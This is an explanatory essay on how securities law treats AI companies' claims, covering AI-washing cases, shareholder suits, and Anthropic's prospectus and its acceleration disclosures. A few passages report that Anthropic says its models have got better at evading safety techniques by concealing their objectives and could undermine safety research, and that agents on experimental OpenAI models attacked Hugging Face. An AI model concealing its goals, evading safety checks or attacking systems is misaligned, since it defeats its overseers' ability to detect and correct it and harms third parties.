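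The EU also replaced the condition about misleading the public with a more specific one. A company can't delay disclosing inside information that contrasts with its latest public statements on the same subject. Mondaq's *Inside Information in Protracted Processes* reports that a regulation adopted in April 2026 lists situations in which such a contrast exists. For example, if a listed company had told investors to expect no savings in training costs and then found a way to cut them by 80%, it could lose the right to keep the discovery secret. In the United States, it might have no duty to update a forecast that was honest when made.

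The two systems also differ when a secret leaks. In the EU and the UK, a company that is delaying an announcement must publish once it can no longer keep the information confidential, and a sufficiently accurate rumour triggers that duty. If Texas Gulf's shares had traded in London under today's rules, the company could not have answered "no comment" once the newspapers had the story broadly right. In New York, it could probably have stayed silent until it had bought the last of the land.

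## What happens to companies that exaggerate their AI?

Rule 10b-5 covers exaggeration as well as false denials, and it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. When a company is selling shares, the SEC can also use Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids obtaining money through untrue or misleading statements of material fact. Carelessness is enough to violate that section, so the SEC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Even so, many of AI executives' boldest claims carry little legal risk, because courts treat boasts, opinions and predictions more leniently than statements of fact.

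### Boasts, opinions and predictions

Lawyers call a boast puffery if it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. When shareholders sued JPMorgan Chase over its dealings with Enron, the Second Circuit held in 2009 that the bank's claim to have "set the standard" for integrity was puffery. A claim to have the world's best researchers would probably be puffery too. Zuckerberg's claim that Meta had seen "glimpses" of AI improving itself is harder to classify. It is vague about how much Meta had seen, but it implies that Meta had seen something, which would be false if its researchers had no such results.

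The law protects opinions less than boasts. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it proves wrong. But stating an opinion can still break the law if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that make it misleading. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful would mislead investors if its own lawyers had just advised the opposite.

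In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence). To win a case over that statement, an investor would need evidence that Altman wasn't confident at the time, or that OpenAI's researchers had warned him that a crucial step was missing. Showing in 2030 that OpenAI had failed to build AGI wouldn't be enough. Even with evidence about what Altman believed or was told, both sides could argue at length about what counts as AGI.

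A claim that AGI will arrive "within two years" is a forecast. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a suit over a listed company's forecast if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, investors still have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Warning that a problem might occur does little to protect the company if the problem has already occurred.

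This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings or companies that don't yet file reports with the SEC. OpenAI therefore can't use it, and neither could Anthropic when it was selling its shares in November. That leaves out Tom Brown's prediction, in Anthropic's investor video, that Claude would one day find ways to save computing power entirely by itself. The law also doesn't stop the SEC from suing. But the lack of protection matters less than it seems to, because a forecast is still a kind of opinion. A buyer would have to show that Brown didn't believe the prediction or had left out something that undermined it. And because he said "one day", there is no date by which the prediction could be proved wrong.

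| What an executive might say | How a US court would probably see it | Evidence that could make it unlawful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We have the best AI team in the world" | Puffery | Hardly any |
| "We know how to build AGI" | Opinion | The company's researchers had said that they didn't |
| "We'll have AGI within two years" | Forecast | The company's own plans assumed it would take ten |
| "Our internal model completes 60 of these 100 tasks" | Fact | The real score was 40 |
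| "Our AI does this without human help" | Fact | People were doing the work |

### AI washing

The best-known government cases involve claims like the last one in the table. Regulators use the term "AI washing" for misleading investors or customers about how much AI a company has or what that AI can do.

The SEC brought its first cases over exaggerated AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it didn't have that capability. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC (2024) fined Delphia $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings. The SEC used rules that apply only to investment advisers, so the cases are a poor guide to what an AI developer can tell its shareholders.

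Presto Automation, a closer match, sold restaurants a system that took drive-through orders by voice. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), every unit in use before September 2022 ran on another company's AI, which Presto called "our technology" in its filings. Presto then introduced its own version and claimed in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking, but workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed them about 70% of the time.

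Presto also told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In January 2023, one executive objected internally that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto received about $59 million from two private share sales in this period. It corrected its claims only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again, but considered its financial condition and didn't fine it. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months earlier.

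The SEC also faulted Presto for having no process to check that its filings were accurate. Private companies aren't required to have one, but Anthropic has been since it listed its shares.

Nate, a private company, offered a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025, prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he told investors the app worked "without human intervention" when its automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), he raised over $42 million. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty.

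In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger hid the automation rate even from most employees, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and told people the rate was a "trade secret". Frontier AI companies also cite trade secrets when they withhold evidence, and investors can't easily tell a real secret from an excuse. It helps to let an outsider see the evidence, as Anthropic did when it showed METR much of what it removed from the published assessment.

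Nate's case could be the first of its kind to reach a trial. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that the outer limits of liability for AI washing remain unclear because earlier defendants settled. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, pleaded guilty after the company's IPO documents described impressive results for its fraud-detecting AI that were not based on any data. He was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. In April 2026, prosecutors charged executives of a company that claimed to automate businesses with AI, but the charges concerned its finances rather than its technology.

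In all these cases, investigators could check a claim about the present against concrete evidence, such as a supplier's contract or the number of people entering orders, and no court had to decide how intelligent a model was. Quinn Emanuel finds the same pattern in older technology cases. Theranos raised more than $700 million for a blood-testing device that could run only a few of the tests it advertised, and the truck maker Nikola filmed a prototype that seemed to be driving under its own power but was rolling downhill.

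The fines would hardly deter a frontier AI company. The largest company penalty in Quinn Emanuel's survey was Nikola's $125 million. When OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, a claim that lifted its share price by 1% would have been worth about $1.2 billion. Executives have more to fear, since they can go to prison or be barred from running a listed company.

### Lawsuits by shareholders

Shareholders usually sue in a class action, in which a few of them represent everyone who lost money in the same way. They filed 15 AI-related cases in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). Seven involved companies developing AI, and most of the others concerned data centres or hardware.

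The companies in the 15 cases lost $385 billion in market value when the alleged truth came out, 73% of the total for all securities class actions in that period. This greatly overstates what investors could recover, because it includes losses on shares bought long before anyone made a misleading statement. A few giant companies also dominate the figures. When Cornerstone Research measured losses from each company's highest value instead, two cases accounted for more than 90% of the AI-related total.

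Shareholders have sued Microsoft over several kinds of AI claims. In June 2026, a public pension fund alleged that the company had hidden problems with its Copilot products and the strain that AI demand was putting on its cloud business (Levine, 2026, *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit*). Another suit, in August, accuses Microsoft's leaders of promoting the company's AI success while it was falling behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. That accusation comes close to saying that Microsoft misstated its lead, but "falling behind" is hard to prove without an agreed measure.

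A suit filed against Alphabet on 2 October concerns its statements about an unreleased model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) quotes the complaint in detail. On 19 May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the model was "showing great improvements" and would arrive the next month. On 3 June, he told investors he expected it in June. On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule and that Google had changed its training data in late June, with disappointing results. Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% that day. Google later dropped the model and announced Gemini 4 Argon instead.

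The complaint alleges that Pichai concealed disappointing training results, but the only setback it identifies happened after both of his statements. "Great improvements" may be puffery, and the June date was a forecast. The case is in California, where the Ninth Circuit has been generous to companies that miss their targets. In 2021 the court ruled that the 1995 law protected Tesla's statements that it was on track to meet a Model 3 production target, although investors alleged that managers knew it wasn't. To win, Alphabet's shareholders will probably need evidence from before 3 June that Google knew the model would be late.

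The shareholders have since widened their case. Glancy Law's *Alphabet Inc* (2026), from one of the law firms bringing the case, says that Alphabet also failed to disclose that growth in AI Mode, its AI search feature, was hurting search revenue. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after it discussed this with its results in October. This claim may be easier to prove than one about a training run because revenue from AI searches shows up in the company's accounts, but the shareholders would still have to show what managers knew and when.

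### Why internal models are harder to sue over

The 1995 law makes it hard to use a lawsuit to find out what an internal model can do. Investors must set out specific facts that strongly suggest the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They normally can't demand the company's internal documents until a judge rules that these facts are sufficient. An investor who suspects a company invented a test score therefore needs a leak, a former employee or a published investigation to get started.

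Presto's customers could have noticed that people were taking their orders, but a company's internal model has no customers who could check claims about it. Even experts with full access to the model might disagree about whether it makes researchers four times as productive. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code is specific enough to be legally risky if wrong, because the company's records would show whether it was true. The law therefore gives executives a reason to offer "glimpses" rather than percentages, which leaves investors with less evidence.

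Internal models can also cast doubt on a company's claims by causing trouble outside the company. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. California has since sued OpenAI. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had assured the public it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. The state is suing under consumer-protection and nuisance law, so it doesn't have to show that any investor lost money.

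### Does the law punish hype more than understatement?

Losses from ordinary share trading are no reason to treat hype as worse than understatement. Suppose a company's shares are really worth $100 each, and investors trade 10 million of them before learning the truth. Buyers overpay by $200 million if hype has raised the price to $120, and sellers lose the same amount if understatement has held it down to $80. Either group can sue under Rule 10b-5, as people who had sold Basic's shares too cheaply did.

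The balance changes when the company itself sells shares, because understatement then gives the buyers a bargain. Existing owners lose, and so does anyone who stayed away because the company looked weak.

In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court held that only people who actually bought or sold shares can sue under Rule 10b-5, which excludes anyone whom a company's understatement put off buying. Blue Chip ran a rewards scheme for shoppers, and to settle an antitrust case it had to offer shares at a bargain price to shops that had used its stamps. One shop that didn't buy alleged that Blue Chip had deliberately made its prospectus too gloomy so that it could later sell the rejected shares to the public for more. The Court limited suits to buyers and sellers partly because anyone could claim afterwards that they would have bought. That limit also excludes shareholders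 whom hype persuaded not to sell.

The SEC can also pursue hype more easily than understatement. Section 17(a)(2) covers fraud in selling shares, and the SEC only has to prove negligence. If a company talks its share price down and then buys shares back, the SEC has to use Rule 10b-5 and prove intent or recklessness.

Hype is also more likely to come to light than understatement, because a launch date passes, a customer complains or the company runs out of money. Nate collapsed about a year after a news article questioned its use of AI. When a company with a hidden lead releases a strong model, outsiders can see that the model is good but not how long the company has had it. They know that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before launching it because OpenAI chose to disclose the date. An employee could report a false denial, but the SEC pays whistleblowers only when the penalties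 in a case exceed $1 million, so nobody would have received an award for reporting Presto.

Investors and their lawyers also look for fraud mainly after a price falls. Cornerstone Research found that the median drop when the alleged truth emerged was 23% in the first half of 2026. If the news is good, most shareholders are pleased, and those who sold too early may blame themselves. Investors can also excuse hype when a company succeeds. Anthropic's 2023 investors made a fortune, so they had no reason to sue over its promise of a model "ten times better".

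Understatement can also lead to legal liability. Randall (2026) reports in *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* that a jury found Elon Musk liable in March 2026 for false or misleading statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter. Musk had agreed to buy Twitter, and the investors who sued had sold their shares after he disparaged the company. He had an obvious motive for lowering the price, which an AI company hiding a lead from rivals usually doesn't have.

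A company that explains its results without mentioning AI can be accused of telling a half-truth, as a case against the healthcare company CVS shows. CVS credited its results to factors such as "strong underlying performance". Investors allege that it had actually relied on AI and advance-approval requirements to deny claims improperly. According to BFA (2026), the investors' law firm, a judge put the savings from these practices at $1.1 billion and let part of the case proceed in August 2026. An AI company could face a similar argument if it credited its faster progress to hiring when it knew that its internal models were responsible, although CVS allegedly hid misconduct rather than a technical lead.

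Overall, the law favours understatement, mostly because a company can hide a lead by saying nothing but can't exaggerate without making a claim. But a denial such as "We have no model better than the one we sell" is riskier than predicting superintelligence within two years, because it is a statement of present fact that the company's own test results could disprove.

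## What did Anthropic's share prospectus reveal, and what did it leave out?

A private company can hide a lead over its rivals by saying nothing, but it loses part of that protection when it goes public. It has to describe its business publicly, and even honest mistakes in that description can cost it money. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Rivals could learn a great deal from it about the company's finances but much less about its research. Anthropic did disclose one important fact about its research, in a warning that it rewrote twice.

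### What Anthropic told investors about Claude

Anthropic reported in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In June, Anthropic had said the increase was eightfold.

The two figures are only roughly consistent. If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as they did in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%, so either "over 90%" is a cautious description or the two figures count different things. They are also a poor measure of research speed. Code per engineer rose more than fivefold within months, while METR thought Anthropic's overall pace was only about double what it had been in 2024 and most of 2025. But such figures are useful to a company because they impress investors without revealing anything a competitor could copy.

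Anthropic revealed more about its plans. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. It has told its shareholders that, unlike many software companies, it probably can't do well with the second-best product.

The prospectus also told investors that Anthropic might hold back recursive self-improvement, even if that is what they are paying for. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if Claude becomes able to. The company was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in charge.

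The claims about science mix facts with hopes. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it has begun to make biological discoveries with Claude, including a molecular machine that "might" become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". Anthropic states the discovery as fact and could be liable if the statement were false. It presents gene editing only as a possibility, along with cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

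### Ninety-four pages of risks

About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It adds that a disaster could be too big for the entire insurance industry to cover.

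A long list of risks is weak evidence of candour, because a company's lawyers include every risk they can think of to help defend the company if one comes true. Admissions about the present are more informative. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline as a result. It also says the models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Rivals can also learn something from these warnings about how capable the models are.

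The prospectus also warns of political risks. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals panel upheld the company's designation as a risk to the military's supply chain. Nolan also singles out a warning about the reputation of Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

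### What rivals could and couldn't work out

The prospectus gave rivals a detailed picture of Anthropic's spending. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists commitments of about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that a week later Anthropic had raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion and put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. That total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

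虎嗅网 also reports that computing and infrastructure cost 160% of revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Revenue was $4.6 billion and $16.3 billion in those periods, so Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion in all of 2025 and $7.8 billion in half of 2026. A competitor can therefore see that its rate of spending roughly doubled while its revenue grew much faster, but can't tell from the total how much was spent on training or on any one model.

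Anthropic disclosed that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. A rival's sales team could also learn from this how much of the business it could damage by winning over a few hundred companies.

The METR assessment helps show what Anthropic left out of its prospectus. Anthropic could redact information from the assessment only if it wasn't public when METR published on 5 November, and two versions of the prospectus were already out by then. So neither version can have included the evidence Anthropic redacted, such as its estimates of algorithmic progress, details of its bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The form doesn't directly require companies to disclose any of this, or their training methods and internal models' test scores.

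Anthropic's founders are also well placed to keep such secrets. A special class of share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's filing, although a separate trust can choose most of the directors. Shareholders who think secrecy is holding down the share price can sell, but they can't outvote the founders where the founders hold a majority.

### The missing third quarter

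The version of 26 October contained accounts only up to the end of June. In the second quarter, revenue more than doubled and Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million. The amendment a week later showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, although revenue had grown by 47%, to just under $17.0 billion. Rijo reports that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power it books years ahead, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

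Some people accused Anthropic of hiding the quarter on purpose. They could point out that the first version of the filing gave flattering customer numbers up to 30 September, including more than 11,900 customers that had each spent $100,000 or more in a year, even though its accounts stopped just before the bad news.

Mowshowitz thought the accusation unrealistic, because Anthropic couldn't have prepared accounts to the required standard within 26 days of the quarter's end. Counting customers is also much quicker than preparing accounts. He expected the next amendment to include the accounts, and it did.

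The timing supports this innocent explanation. Congress has cut the time a company must wait between publishing its prospectus and starting a sales tour from 21 days to 15, and the SEC applies the same period to larger companies. Anthropic began its tour on 10 November, the minimum 15 days after filing, so waiting for the third-quarter accounts before filing would have delayed the sale. Anthropic still needed those accounts to sell the shares. Interim accounts normally go stale after about four and a half months, so the June figures would have expired before it set its price on 18 November.

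At most, then, Anthropic gained a week of better headlines. The choice of profit measure was probably more likely to mislead investors. Before the amendment, Bloomberg had reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter, which implies a profit of roughly $1.8 billion. Companies calculate adjusted profit by leaving out costs they consider unusual, and leaving out the donation charge alone turns the official loss into a profit of $1.4 billion.

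### A warning in three versions

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the three versions. The most interesting changes were in a paragraph about AI speeding up Anthropic's research.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration, although it had not found that any current model did so. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" and dropped the sentence about current models.

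The policy's threshold is a doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress from a baseline, either observed or expected. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, not just more staff or chips, and the acceleration must seem likely to continue. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two conclusions can both be true because the report assessed only that model.

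Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had told the public that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. New evidence could explain the change. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed that threshold by mid-July, but much may have happened since.

The law may have contributed too. A warning that something might happen gives a company little protection if it has already happened, and the 2 November edit fixed that weakness. Anthropic also faced much stricter liability for the prospectus than for its August safety report, so its lawyers had more reason to insist on the uncomfortable detail. By 10 November they had another reason, because METR had just published its own estimate of a doubling and disclosing less in the prospectus would have looked evasive.

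Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. This suggests that the listing led Anthropic to disclose the decision sooner, though the company had said in the Mythos 5.2 report that it would soon publish more about acceleration.

It is hard to tell what investors made of the decision. Anthropic disclosed it on the day it set its price range, which valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). The shares weren't trading yet, so the price couldn't show how investors reacted. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) passes on a report that strong demand pushed the final price above expectations. On 19 November the shares closed 17% above that price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17%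 above IPO price*). At the closing price, the same shares would have raised nearly $14 billion more. Investors clearly wanted the shares, but revenue growth alone could explain that.

### Is the redacted evidence material?

METR's readers knew that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Five days later, Anthropic began selling shares to the public, which raises the question of whether the missing evidence was a material fact for the buyers.

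Under the Supreme Court's test, the omitted evidence is material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information for a reasonable investor. There is a good argument that some of it would have. Anthropic has told investors that its success depends on closing the loop, and the evidence bears directly on how soon it might do so. Suppose that closing the loop first would add $2 trillion to Anthropic's value, and that the evidence would raise an investor's estimate of the chance of this from 30% to 40%. That increase would be worth $200 billion, or about 13% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion. Evidence that a bottleneck was about to slow Anthropic down could lower an investor's valuation by just as much.

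The argument against is that a reasonable investor might have paid the same price after seeing all the information. Buyers could already read METR's estimate that the pace had doubled, its wide range of uncertainty, and Anthropic's own statement that it had met the threshold. METR's judgement after seeing everything was also close to the figure from the public index.

Under *Basic*, Anthropic's concern about helping competitors has no bearing on whether the measurements are material. But a company can keep even a material fact secret unless it has a duty to disclose it, and the form requires Anthropic to describe known trends, not to publish the measurements behind them. Anthropic did describe the trend, so a buyer would have to show that the description was misleading without the measurements.

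The omission of the forecasts is the hardest to judge, because Anthropic based its decision partly on its expectations for future models. Zinner notes that it didn't say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Under *Omnicare*, buyers can assume that an opinion fairly reflects what the company knows. If Anthropic expected its pace to settle at 2.2 times the baseline, "we have met this threshold" would be a fair summary. If it expected to reach six times the baseline within a year, or to double its pace briefly and then stall, the same words could give the wrong impression. Buyers would be likely to lose money only if there were a stall, and a brief doubling would also seem to conflict with the policy's requirement that the trend look likely to continue.

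Nothing public suggests that the forecasts contradict the prospectus. The conclusions were probably material, and Anthropic disclosed them. Most of the raw evidence probably wasn't material, because few investors could have interpreted it. SEC staff can question a company privately about its draft, and they publish the letters no sooner than 20 business days after finishing their review, which here means mid-December at the earliest. Those letters could show whether the staff asked about acceleration and whether their questions led to either edit.

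### Why the June announcement was so short

The notice Anthropic published on 1 June has seven sentences, three of which are legal disclaimers. In the other four, Anthropic reports the draft but leaves open the price and size of the sale and whether it will happen.

US law forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it has publicly filed a registration statement, and a confidential draft doesn't count. The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. Rule 135, which Anthropic cited, allows a notice with the basic terms of the offering and no sales pitch. Anthropic could sound out big institutions in private, but it couldn't promote its shares to everyone else until 26 October.

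If a company breaks this rule, the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to return their shares for a refund for up to a year. In 2004, Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* that came out shortly before the company's shares went on sale, and Google had to add the whole article to its prospectus. In 2011, Groupon's chairman told a reporter that the company would be "wildly profitable", and Groupon had to tell investors to disregard the remark.

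An SEC safe harbour lets a company that isn't yet listed keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives customers and others, but it doesn't cover forecasts. Anthropic's post on self-improvement, published three days after the notice, contained both factual information and forecasts. A forecast outside the safe harbour isn't automatically an offer, and Anthropic could argue that it had started publishing on the subject a month earlier, for researchers and policymakers. But it is hard to separate these readers from investors when a company's research is also its main attraction to investors.

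These rules make it harder for rivals to interpret a company's silence before an offering. The company may have had a breakthrough or a failure, or its lawyers may just be cautious.

Once the prospectus is public, the limits loosen and executives can pitch the shares in meetings and on video. Under SEC rules, a company selling shares for the first time must either file such a video or put a version online for everyone, so Anthropic's competitors could watch its pitch too. Inquisitr quotes Amodei promising "an age of miracles" in the video. That prediction is too vague to help a rival and probably too vague to support a lawsuit.

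### What SpaceX and Amazon disclosed

Anthropic did not control what its partners disclosed. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, 12 days before Anthropic's notice and five months before Anthropic's own filing. SpaceX said in the prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, with lower fees for the first two months (quoted in Willison, 2026).

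SpaceX had its own reasons to name such a big customer. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* points out that SpaceX's AI business had just lost $2.469 billion in a quarter. Investors would want to know how the company planned to cover such losses. After the $1.25 billion monthly figure became public, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the contract's value over its full term. But either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed to only about three months of fees, or $3.75 billion at the full rate. This clause may interest competitors more than the price, because Anthropic could lose a large supply of chips within a few months if SpaceX decided to keep them for Grok.

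Rivals such as OpenAI can also combine one company's filing with another's. Anthropic disclosed in November that it had spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, but it did not have to name a supplier. If the SpaceX contract counts as short-term, its fees would account for about three quarters of that total, though this is a guess.

Shareholders' reports can be just as revealing. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, reported in July that it had marked up its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in one quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon also disclosed that $15.0 billion was left on a funding facility that would expire 30 months after a "liquidity event", which normally includes a listing. Anthropic's own draft prospectus was still secret at the time. A frontier AI company that depends on listed suppliers and investors therefore can't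 keep all of its finances secret just by staying unlisted.

### OpenAI waits

OpenAI has also submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, so outsiders don't know how it describes the company's research. In June, OpenAI was reportedly considering delaying its IPO until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By then the explanation was no longer the market, and *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) connects the delay with growing concern about safety.

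Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't test either without the draft. OpenAI has since had another reason to wait. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cut its private fundraising targets because investors showed less interest than it had expected, though the valuation it now wants is still well above $1 trillion.

Waiting lets OpenAI see how investors and the SEC respond to Anthropic's disclosures before making its own. It also lets OpenAI put off saying publicly whether its models are speeding up its research enough to count as a known trend. But if OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, it will give up some privacy by waiting. From about mid-February, its registration statement will need to include audited accounts for all of 2026. When a company publishes its registration statement, it must also publish its earlier confidential drafts, so Anthropic will be able to read what OpenAI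 told the SEC in 2026 and see what it changed.

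## What do executives' statements and safety disclosures tell rivals?

Lawyers check every line of a prospectus, but executives also write essays, give interviews and post on social media. An executive may write an essay for lawmakers, but investors, recruits and competitors can read it within the hour.

Public statements are also hard to take back. A correction rarely reaches everyone who heard the original, and it comes too late for a rival that has already started a project in response. The correction itself can reveal information, because listeners will ask why the company made it.

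### Two messages in January 2025

In early January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Over the next two weeks, rumours of a secret breakthrough spread online. On 19 January, Axios reported that Altman would give US officials a closed-door briefing at the end of the month. The next day he posted that the "twitter hype is out of control again". He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

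The two messages are compatible, since a company can know how to build something without having built it, but they suited different audiences. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The plan needed investors who believed the blog post. o3-mini, the modest model that OpenAI released on 31 January, would have disappointed customers who expected AGI in February.

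A rival could learn little from either message. The blog post gave no method and no date. The denial was more specific, and OpenAI would have looked foolish if it had then released AGI in February. But the denial ruled out only AGI, so OpenAI could still have had a model far better than anyone else's. The blog post also stayed online after the denial, so investors could still read it.

### A warning that is also a sales pitch

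In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for AI companies to slow down. One was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors.

Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wanted governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. The evaluators would check that companies kept to any agreement.

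Faster progress gave lawmakers a reason to regulate and investors a reason to buy Anthropic's shares once they went on sale. Rivals learned that AI was now speeding up research a good deal at one of the leading companies, though not how. A careful rival could also compare the essay with Anthropic's Risk Report from a month earlier, in which Anthropic said that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research, and suspect that the speedup was close to twofold.

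Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was asking everyone to slow down while his company was winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown that keeps every company in its place helps the leader. But Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably, which would be odd if they thought the plan would only protect Anthropic's lead. They may have hoped to catch up during a slowdown, or they may have agreed in public because doing so required little of them.

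In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described the conflict a leading company faces. A company that is ahead can pull others more strongly towards safer habits, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He said Anthropic had several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and enforcing them would require someone to measure the speed of AI development.

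### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic had started publishing such measurements on 17 September, a few days after Amodei's first essay. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

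Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that AI leads a piece of work when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends on how those models distinguish leading from helping.

A rival can't work out Anthropic's research speed from the 26% of work that Claude leads. If that work took people no time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would finish in 74% of the time, making them about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or much larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

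The change since February is more useful to a rival. A company whose models lead 5% of its research learns that a much higher share is possible and that the increase can take months instead of years. The company doesn't learn which tasks Claude leads or how Anthropic checks the results.

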